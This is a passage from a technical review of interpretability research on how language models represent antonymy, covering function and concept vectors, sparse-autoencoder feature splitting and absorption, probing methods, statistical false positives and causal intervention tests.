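The antonym function vector came from lists of word pairs, and the antonym features in Claude and Gemma came from particular dictionaries. Both findings could partly be products of the method. If a model has one representation of antonymy, the same representation should appear whether the prompt is a list of examples, a plain question, a multiple-choice test or a French text. If "the antonym feature" is part of the model, a dictionary of another size should contain it too.

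### Heads that ignore the format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, compared prompt formats in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Their follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), added two Qwen models from Alibaba and used seven relations, including antonymy, synonymy, translation and cause to effect. Each relation came in three formats: lists of word pairs in English, lists in another language (usually French), and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

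To find heads that represent the relation and ignore the format, they used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience:

1. Record one head's output at the last token of every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs in all.
3. Make a second table with a 1 for each pair of prompts that share a relation, whatever their formats, and a 0 for every other pair.
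4. Compute the rank correlation between the two tables. This is the head's score.

A head scores high if its outputs are similar for English and French antonym lists but differ between English antonym and English synonym lists. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the few highest-scoring heads. For comparison, the researchers built function vectors from the heads with the largest causal effects.

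### Do antonym vectors from different formats agree?

Function vectors varied with the prompt format. In the larger Llama model, the vectors for one relation were nearly at right angles when one came from word lists and the other from multiple-choice questions, while vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation. In the 2025 experiments, their average similarity for the same relation was 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between word lists and multiple-choice questions.

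The two methods also selected different heads. This is how many heads the two rankings had in common, with the number that two random sets of 100 would share:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the top 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Among the top 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Among the top 100 | 28 | 6 | 39 | 13 |
| Top 100, by chance | 10 | 2 | 13 | 2 |

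Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", while a concept vector represents "antonym".

The angle between two vectors is weak evidence for the first half of this conclusion, because a large format component can hide a small shared one. Suppose a head outputs (10, 0, 1) for antonym lists and (0, 10, 1) for multiple-choice antonyms, where the last number represents antonymy. The cosine similarity is only about 0.01, although both vectors contain the same antonymy component. The similarity analysis would also give such a head a low score, so the separation between the two sets of heads could partly result from how the researchers chose them. Subtracting each format's average over all seven relations before comparing the vectors would help settle this.

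Their patching experiment suggests that the formats share something. They copied the outputs of attention heads from prompts in one format into scrambled prompts in another and averaged the results over relations. The best single head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41 when patched from French lists to English lists, by 0.23 from multiple choice to English lists, and by only 0.02 from English lists to multiple choice. In every test, the five best heads included some of the usual function-vector heads and none of the top concept-vector heads.

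A model could answer the multiple-choice questions correctly without identifying the relation, because the wrong options are random answers to other questions. The options for "spherical", for example, were "unconstitutional", "flat", "demand" and "healthy", and a model could choose "flat" just because it is the only related word. That may be one reason why function vectors for different relations look so similar in this format. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer with the word itself, so the need to answer with a letter does not explain the similarity.

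### Steering with each kind of vector

To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers mixed antonym pairs with translations from English into French and ended the prompt with a new English word. Left alone, the larger Llama model usually translated. After "salty", it gave a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". These are the largest changes after adding an antonym vector, in percentage points:

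| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English lists | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French lists | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (as in "sucré" and "doux") | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector also encoded the prompt format, including the bracket that precedes a letter such as "(b)". The concept vector from multiple-choice questions favoured "sweet", so the model had represented the relation there even if it did not need to. This example covers one word in one model, but Opiełka and colleagues found the same tendency over 100 prompts for each relation. Concept vectors had more consistent effects across formats, while function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched. In the 2025 experiments, however, neither kind of vector had much effect when it came from multiple-choice questions.

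In one test, the prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with translations into English, and the concept vector came from English antonym lists. The vector pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). Much like the antonym features in Claude, the vector apparently strengthens the task "give the opposite", while the prompt determines the language.

But concept vectors rarely get a model to produce antonyms when the prompt has no examples. Opiełka and colleagues got antonyms about 50% of the time with function vectors and 14% with concept vectors in the smaller Llama model, and 58% and 2% in the larger one. The concept vector could also represent the correct relation when the model's answer was wrong. It may belong to a stage that detects the relation before other heads act on it, or to a parallel route that normally has little effect on the answer.

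Later work makes it less likely that the concept heads have no effect on a model's output. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, gave 17 models puzzles that required continuing a pattern such as AAABAAA with B. They removed heads in order of their scores and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random heads. In all 17 models, removing either concept heads or function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. The difference was up to 20.7 percentage points for concept heads and up to 42.6 for function-vector heads. The 20.7-point difference required removing almost a fifth of all heads, though, and the task was not antonymy.

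A model can also do well without a representation that holds across formats. In Opiełka and colleagues' experiments, no attention head scored above 0.16 for "next" and "previous" (as in the days of the week), compared with 0.75 for relations such as antonymy. The larger Llama model still got 98% of these items right. Good performance on antonyms in every format would therefore not be evidence of a common representation.

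### Instructions compared with examples

A user can ask for opposites with a list of pairs or with an instruction such as "Give the opposite of each word". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two methods produce the same function vector. They used about 50 of Todd and colleagues' tasks and had a large Llama model write instructions for each.

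To find the attention heads involved when a prompt gives examples, they shuffled the answers, as Todd and colleagues had. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text that should carry no information about the task. They used random strings of tokens to which the model assigned about equal probability, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. They then selected the 20 heads that did most to restore the right answer.

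In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy on prompts with no examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50%. But the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 7 in common in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B. That is still about ten times the overlap expected by chance, which is less than one head in either model. The heads' scores are averages over all tasks, so the overlap for antonyms alone could be larger or smaller.

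Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors at once, which usually worked better than adding either alone. The two vectors may carry different information, but in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention.

The researchers also put activations from examples into heads selected with instructions, then did the reverse. Accuracy fell both times, but usually less in the first case. They infer that some of the heads models use for instructions play a minor part with examples, while the main heads for examples help less with instructions. Their method did not find a common representation, but they note that this does not prove none exists.

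The prompts for Claude and Llama named the relation with the word "opposite", while those for GPT-J and Gemma gave only pairs of antonyms. This difference could explain some of the disagreement among the earlier results about where models encode antonymy.

### Feature splitting and absorption

The number of features that represent a property can also depend on the dictionary. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 and 65,000 features, using the first letter of a word because the right answer is certain. In one dictionary, two features covered words that start with "L", one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. This is feature splitting, in which a larger or sparser dictionary has several narrow features where another has one broad feature.

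Splitting is fairly harmless if researchers notice it, because the split features together still cover the original concept. Absorption is harder to notice. In one dictionary, feature 6,510 was active on most words that start with "S", but not on "short". Feature 1,085 was active on "short" and also added the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

Absorption happens because an SAE is trained to use few active features. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short". Whenever the model processes "short", its activations contain s + w. An SAE with separate features for s and w needs both to be active to reconstruct this sum. If the second feature outputs s + w instead of w, it gives the same reconstruction while the first stays inactive. This works whenever a specific feature occurs only together with a general one. Chanin and colleagues found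 absorption in every dictionary they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones.

The choice of dictionary could change how antonymy appears to be encoded. In a hypothetical example, a small dictionary has one feature for "an opposite comes next", and a larger one splits it into a feature for adjectives and another for nouns and verbs. A third dictionary keeps the general feature but also has one for "the opposite of a temperature word comes next", which absorbs the antonym direction, so the general feature does not activate after "hot". A researcher using the first dictionary would report one antonym feature, and a researcher using the second would report two. A researcher using the third might report that the antonym feature strangely leaves out temperature words, even though the model had treated "hot" like any other word.

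Splitting also affects tests that score features one at a time. If two features each supply half of a direction, each gets a lower score than a single feature supplying the whole direction would, and both may fall below the threshold. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests this as one reason a smaller share of features passed its tests in a Llama dictionary than in a Gemma dictionary half the size.

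### Do dictionaries have natural units?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that making a dictionary larger does not guarantee that it will contain the model's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test whether dictionaries are complete, they trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If adding a feature reduces the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, the feature carries information that was missing. If the error grows, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Features tended to add missing information when their cosine similarity to every feature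 in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary had no counterpart in the smallest.

One study trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary to test whether its features could be broken down further. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 units. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into units such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with "E". These breakdowns are incomplete, since the second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. But its units resembled the features of an ordinary small dictionary, which suggests that large dictionaries partly consist of combinations of features from small ones.

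The pressure to use few features at once also explains this. A dictionary with six features can represent three colours and three shapes, but it needs two features to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. Similarly, a large dictionary might combine "opposite" and "size" into one feature for "opposite of a size word". Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, but they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

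The strongest reply came in October 2026. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model's activations are sums of a few true features from a long list. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary with m features recovers true feature i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m),

where p_i is how often the feature is active, C is a constant, and T(m) is the sum of these frequencies for all features that rank below the m most common. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the dictionary recovers more features. It should also keep the common ones it already had.

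Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Some broad features disappeared through splitting but came back in larger dictionaries. One, for words that begin with "a", got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved at the largest sizes. This decline disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per text as the largest, so they suspect that splitting results mainly from too strict a limit on active features.

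These results weaken the claim that features are arbitrary, but they do not solve the problem for antonymy. Almost a third of the directions did not persist. The experiments used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and do not predict the next word. The broad features they tracked were for prefixes, places and species, not relations between words. Kharlapenko and colleagues' cleaned task vectors in Gemma 2 seemed to contain more strong features when the dictionary was larger, but that comparison covers only two sizes.

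Even the question of whether two dictionaries contain the same feature has several answers. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish similarity in direction, in activation and in effect on the output. They measure similarity in activation by

ρ = E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] E[h₂²]),

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the two features and E is the average over texts. Take the hypothetical antonym feature that splits in two, and suppose that adjectives account for 64% of its average squared activation. If all three features have the same direction, a comparison of directions finds them identical. By activation, the general feature has a similarity of √0.64 = 0.8 to the adjective feature and √0.36 = 0.6 to the other, and the two parts have a similarity of 0 to each other. With a threshold of 0.7, the adjective feature would count as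 the old antonym feature and the other part would count as new.

### Counting features and measuring effects

If the number of antonym features changes with the size of the dictionary, the question of whether antonymy has one feature or many can only be answered for a specific dictionary. This would also apply to the group of antonym features in Claude, which comes from a single dictionary of 30 million features. If Peng and colleagues are right, the number might stabilize in very large dictionaries, but nobody has yet shown this for a relation.

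The counter-argument is that effects on the output do not depend on how researchers divide up the activations. Suppose the residual stream contains an antonym direction after "hot". One dictionary attributes it to a general antonym feature, another to a feature for adjectives, and a third to a feature for temperature words. Removing the direction changes the stream in the same way in all three cases, so it has the same effect on the model's answer. Researchers can also compute the antonym function vector without using a dictionary.

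In an experiment of this kind on the word "short", Chanin and colleagues found that ablating feature 1,085 strongly reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature before ablating it, the ablation had no significant effect. The direction therefore affected the model's output even though it was part of a dictionary feature for another concept. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of absorption, likewise reports that interventions on the space spanned by a whole family of features affect behaviour. Kharlapenko and colleagues' cleaned task vectors kept their effect across Gemma 2 dictionaries of various sizes.

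This reply works for directions and for whole groups of features, but not for single features. Setting the general antonym feature to zero would disrupt "hot" and "cold" in the small dictionary but not in the hypothetical dictionary with absorption. So a finding that ablating "the antonym feature" had little effect still depends on the dictionary. The prompt format also affects interventions, as the bracket after "salty" shows. But researchers can learn about the model itself, without counting features, by testing whether a direction taken from English adjectives also makes it reverse French verbs.

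## How to search for a relation feature

A model might detect that two words are opposites, detect that a prompt requires an opposite, or compute the opposite of a given word. Anyone searching for antonymy has to choose one of these abilities first, because the choice determines what the prompts contain and where to read the activations.

| Ability | Example prompt | Where to read | Main comparison |
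|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising | "hot and cold" | The second word | Synonyms and other related pairs |
| Registering | "The opposite of hot is" | The last token, before the answer | A request for a synonym of "hot" |
| Computing | "The opposite of hot is" | "hot" and the last token | Requests for the opposites of other words |

A single unit is a plausible target when searching for where a model recognises or registers antonymy. When searching for how the model computes a word's opposite, the target is a component or a matrix that does this for many words.

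A direction read at the wrong token can capture the ability to recognise a relation instead of the ability to produce it. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, built directions from sentences that differ in one word, such as "he" or "she". The model's activations before that word are the same in both versions, so the direction has to come from the word itself, which is too late to affect the choice of that word. Similarly, comparing "The opposite of hot is cold" with "The opposite of hot is warm" at the last word gives a direction for recognising opposites, which may not make the model produce them.

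Averaging a neuron's activations over the whole prompt is also risky. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) warn in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that when activations are averaged over French text, a neuron for French nouns looks the same as one for French verbs. Averaging over an antonym prompt would likewise make a neuron that responds to the word "opposite" look like one that helps produce the answer.

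### Prompts that rule out other explanations

The control prompts largely determine what a search finds. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron for politicians. If the controls are random words, the search may find a neuron for people in general. If they are the names of other people, it may find a neuron for anything political. A search for antonymy needs several kinds of control, each aimed at a particular false finding:

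| Control | False finding it removes |
|---|---|
| Synonym requests for the same words | A neuron for "hot", for temperature or for any question about meaning |
| The same template with other relations, such as plurals or translations | A neuron for the template or for one-word answers |
| Many scales, plus pairs such as "dead" and "alive" or "buy" and "sell" | A neuron for size or for gradable adjectives |
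| Several languages | A neuron for requests in English |
| Lists such as "big, small; fast, slow", which don't name the relation | A neuron for the word "opposite" |
| "Opposite" in another sense, as in "the opposite side of the street" | The same |
| The same answer without the relation, as in "Ice feels very" | A neuron that promotes "cold" |
| Words that were not in the selection prompts | A neuron for particular words or pairs |

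Each word should appear equally often with every request, so that the relation can't be inferred from the word alone. It also makes sense to keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) did for *MIB*, their benchmark of interpretability methods.

Synonym requests are the most important control because comparing them with requests for opposites cancels whatever the two share, such as the need for a word related to a recent one. Comparisons with requests for plurals or capitals may not cancel this, but a good candidate should still separate requests for opposites from all three.

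### How many neurons pass by chance

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 MLP neurons. Suppose a researcher runs six antonym prompts and six controls and looks for neurons that are more active on every antonym prompt than on any control. If a neuron's activation is pure noise, any six of the 12 prompts are equally likely to rank highest. There are

12! / (6! × 6!) = 924

ways to choose those six, and only one of them consists of the six antonym prompts. The neuron therefore passes with probability 1/924, and if all the neurons were noise, about 496 would pass.

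With 20 prompts of each kind, the number of ways rises to about 138 billion, and the expected number of false finds drops to about 0.000003. Thirteen of each are enough to bring the expected number below 0.05.

But perfect separation is a strict test, and a real antonym neuron might fail it because of one odd prompt. Arora and colleagues used AUROC cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.1. If a search accepts any neuron with an AUROC of at least 0.9, the expected number of false positives is about 3,475 with six prompts of each kind and 0.7 with 20 of each. Arora and colleagues had a lower risk of false positives than these figures suggest, because they considered only neurons that had already passed a threshold for their contribution to the answer.

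Each extra choice in the search adds false positives. For example, checking five token positions and accepting separation in either direction multiplies the 496 by ten. The simplest remedy is to choose candidates with one set of prompts and test them on another. If 496 noise neurons passed the first test, each would have about a 1 in 924 chance of passing a second test of the same size, so an average of about 0.5 would remain.

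Adding more prompts does not help if they all share the same flaw. If every antonym prompt contains the word "opposite" and no control does, a neuron that responds to that word will separate the two groups as easily with 20 prompts as with six. Ruling out such a neuron requires controls that also contain the word.

In a 2009 neuroscience study, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions that, by chance, seemed to respond. *Go Figure* (2025) points out that the study's famous image shows only the results before correction for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has a similar problem, since probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

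A useful check is to run the whole search on an untrained copy of the model. An untrained network has not learned antonymy, but its activations still depend on the words in the prompt. If the search still finds a relation feature, it is probably detecting differences in wording.

### Sparse probing

A neuron that passes these tests might be the only one that carries the signal, or one of thousands. Gurnee and colleagues introduced sparse probing to find out how many neurons a probe needs:

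1. Record the activation of every neuron in a layer at the chosen token.
2. Rank the neurons, for example by how much their average activation differs between antonym prompts and controls.
3. Train a probe on only the top k neurons, starting with k = 1 and increasing k until the probe uses the whole layer.
4. Test each probe on new words and plot its accuracy against k.

The shape of the curve shows how local the information is. Suppose a neuron's average activation is four standard deviations higher on antonym prompts than on controls. With a threshold halfway between the averages, this neuron alone classifies 98% of prompts correctly, so the curve starts near its maximum. If instead 400 neurons each have a difference of only 0.2 standard deviations, with independent noise, combining k of them multiplies the separation by √k. Accuracy is then 54% with one neuron, 84% with 100, and 98% with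 all 400. A search for a single neuron would succeed only in the first case.

Neurons in real models have correlated noise, and the k neurons that score best individually may duplicate one another. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also tried a method that trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and repeats with fewer neurons each time.

A probe's errors can also show what a neuron represents. If the top neuron is active on nearly all requests for opposites but also on many controls, it may represent something broader than antonymy, such as any request for a related word. If it is active on few controls but is inactive on many requests for opposites, it may represent something narrower, such as opposites of adjectives.

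Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models. The properties included facts about people, such as their occupations, but not antonymy. Early layers tended to represent properties with combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated things. Middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for some broad contexts, such as Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons on average to represent a property, although some properties split into narrower ones as models grew.

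Another control tests whether the neurons themselves are special. Researchers can rotate the activations at random and repeat the search. The rotation mixes the neurons but preserves all distances between activation vectors. If the best mixed unit does as well as the best original neuron, the original neurons have no special role.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied this test to the residual streams of 12 models. For hypernymy, they used sentences such as "Consider caterpillars, and other insects" and replaced "insects" with "gems" in the incorrect version. They measured how strongly the best coordinate correlated with whether a sentence was correct. The correlation was 0.046 higher on average for the original coordinates than for the rotated ones, and it was higher in 10 of the 12 models. In every model,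 the best rotation the researchers found gave a much higher correlation than the original coordinates. The residual stream's coordinates are therefore somewhat less arbitrary than the architecture implies, but reading them one at a time still misses much of the information. The study did not cover MLP neurons, where the same test would be worth running.

### A supervised direction or a dictionary?

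A probe on k neurons needs something to compare it with. The simplest candidate is a single direction built from labelled prompts:

d = (average activation on antonym prompts) − (average activation on controls).

This direction, d, can use every neuron in the layer. If one neuron separates new prompts almost as well as d, the signal is local. If d does much better than the top 100 neurons, the signal is spread out. SAE features belong in the same comparison, with k features tested against k neurons on the same labelled prompts and with the same freedom to choose a layer.

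When researchers know in advance what they are looking for, supervised directions usually outperform SAE features. Drechsel and Herbold compared them in ten models on 15 tasks, including the continents, countries and languages linked to particular places. The difference of averages was the best method for detecting a property. SAE features were the worst for changing the model's output. They raised or lowered the probability of the target word by an average of only 0.050, or 0.075 when the features were chosen at the token before the target. The best directions for changing the output came from gradients, which measure how the model's error would change with its activations or weights. The best method for detecting antonym requests may therefore not be the best for steering a model towards antonyms.

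Mueller and colleagues used a stricter test. They ran a model on one prompt, copied part of its activations into a run on another, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, but 30 + 47 does not. If a direction represents the carried one, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The most successful method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions by training on such swaps. It gave the predicted result in 74% of cases when tested on the position of the right answer in multiple-choice science questions, compared with 55% for selected SAE features. Both figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

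Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons, which reached 69% on the same test. But they use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of any hidden vector, here the residual stream, so the result does not show how MLP neurons would compare.

SAE features also do poorly as inputs to probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes with 16 or 128 SAE features on 113 yes-or-no datasets. A selection procedure chose the best method for each dataset, first from ordinary probes only and then from ordinary and SAE probes together. Including the SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage with few examples or with wrong labels.

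Some gaps between methods are hard to interpret. In one benchmark on controlling the language of Llama's output, a supervised direction scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, caution that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE dictionary may not explain the whole difference. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that some low-ranked features still pointed in nearly the same direction as a supervised probe, probably because of feature splitting, so a comparison that uses only the top feature would miss them.

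Among supervised methods, non-linear ones may work better than a search for a single straight direction. They brought substantial improvements in a 2025 competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Labels may also be unnecessary. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that learns local regions of activation space without them. It beat SAEs by 3 to 16 points on factual attributes and came close to distributed alignment search. Such methods are worth trying for antonyms, where only a curved boundary separated pairs of word vectors.

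Dictionaries are still useful when researchers don't know which categories a model uses, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. A direction trained on antonym labels will look like an antonym direction even if the model's own category is broader, such as contrast in general. The texts that activated Gemma's executor feature suggested that the category might be broader, but researchers get such examples for a supervised direction only if they run it over ordinary text.

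### Testing the effect on the answer

A candidate that predicts the relation may still have no effect on the model's answers. These tests measure that effect directly:

1. *Removal.* On a request for the opposite of "hot", replace the candidate's activation with its value on a request for a synonym of "hot". The model should give fewer antonyms.
2. *Injection.* Add the candidate to a neutral prompt, such as "The word hot means". The model should give more antonyms.
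3. *Swap.* Replace the antonym signal with the signal for another relation. The model should answer according to the new relation.
4. *Random sets.* Repeat each test with random units from the same layers, matched in number and in the size of the change.
5. *Side effects.* Check synonyms, capitals and the prediction of ordinary text.

Using an activation from a real prompt in the removal test keeps the candidate within its normal range, which setting it to zero may not. SAE features need an extra precaution, because the dictionary never rebuilds the activations exactly. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend the edit

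h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where h is the original activation vector, D contains the dictionary's directions, and z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the change. This adds only the intended change. If researchers instead replace h with the dictionary's version, they also lose everything the dictionary failed to capture, and that loss alone could change the answer.

Strong interventions can produce an effect by damaging the model. Drechsel and Herbold therefore limited how much each intervention could worsen the model's predictions of ordinary text. They required the score 1/(1 + L), where L is the model's average error per token, to stay within 1% of its original value. For a model with an error of 3, this allows an increase to about 3.04.

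Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, ran most of these tests on antonyms and other relations in Gemma 2 2B. They grouped SAE features from neighbouring layers whose activations were correlated across a prompt. To swap relations, they set the features for the requested relation to zero and amplified those for another. This worked in 93% of cases for facts about countries and 98% for translation into different languages, but it never worked for antonyms, synonyms or past tenses.

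The test of side effects also went badly for the verb tasks, which included antonyms. Removing the feature groups for these tasks cut accuracy on facts about countries from 100% to 73% and on translation to 64%. Removing the groups for countries did not hurt accuracy on the verb tasks. The researchers' verb features were therefore not specific enough.

Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may capture antonymy better, which fits the success of function vectors. But heads write their output to the residual stream, where these SAEs could have captured it. The search may have missed an antonym feature because it kept only the five most active features at each token. The team also replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and used only eight verbs, several of which have more than one reasonable antonym. The 0% result is therefore stronger evidence against these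 feature groups than against any general antonym signal.

A search should cover attention outputs as well as neurons. It should record each head's output at the last token, compare antonym prompts with the same controls used for neurons, and run the same causal tests. The model should recompute its attention patterns after each intervention, because an antonym signal may act by changing which word a head attends to. If removing neurons or heads separately has little effect, removing both together can show whether each compensates for the loss of the other.

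### What each result would mean

The probes and the causal tests need to be read together:

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| One neuron passes every control, and changing it adds or removes antonyms without harming synonyms | A local code for registering the relation |
| Accuracy rises slowly with k, but one direction adds and removes antonyms for new words, scales and languages | A general signal spread over many neurons |
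| Each direction works for only one scale or language | Separate signals for different kinds of antonym request |
| A probe succeeds, but no intervention changes the answer | The information is present, but the model may not use it |
| Injection works, but removal does not | The signal can trigger the task, but the model has other routes |
| Removal also harms synonyms, capitals and ordinary text | General damage, or a unit with several functions |
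| Attention heads pass the tests, but neurons do not | Heads carry the signal |
| Nothing passes | No signal strong enough for this search to find |

The last result means little unless the search could have detected a feature that was present. Researchers can check this by running the same search on a relation with a known neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, the search should find neuron 8,079 in block 23 for state capitals. If it does, and finds nothing comparable for antonyms, an antonym neuron of similar strength is unlikely. Arora and colleagues' search passed this check for single neurons, but a search for distributed signals needs a separate check. Researchers could add a weak artificial signal along a random direction and measure how strong it must be for the search to detect it.

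### Removing or monitoring a relation

Silencing one neuron will rarely remove a relation. When Liu and colleagues silenced 3,000 neurons for each of 12 relations in two Llama 2 models, accuracy fell to zero for only one relation in one model. Changing a single dictionary feature has a larger effect but doesn't always work. In Deng and colleagues' experiment with countries, changing only the most influential feature for each relation swapped the relation in 83% of cases, compared with 93% for the whole group. Removing a relation will probably require changing many units or a direction, then testing the model with wordings and languages that were not used to choose what to change.

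A monitor that reads only one unit has a similar weakness. If the unit responds to English questions containing the word "opposite", the monitor could miss the same request in French or as a list of examples. Information may also be present when its dictionary feature is inactive, because another feature may have absorbed it. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another, for example by translating the sentences or changing the names. Probes on SAE features often generalized worse than ordinary probes on the full activations. A monitor for antonym requests should therefore read the full activations, and its developers should test it on at least one language and one prompt format that were not used to build it.
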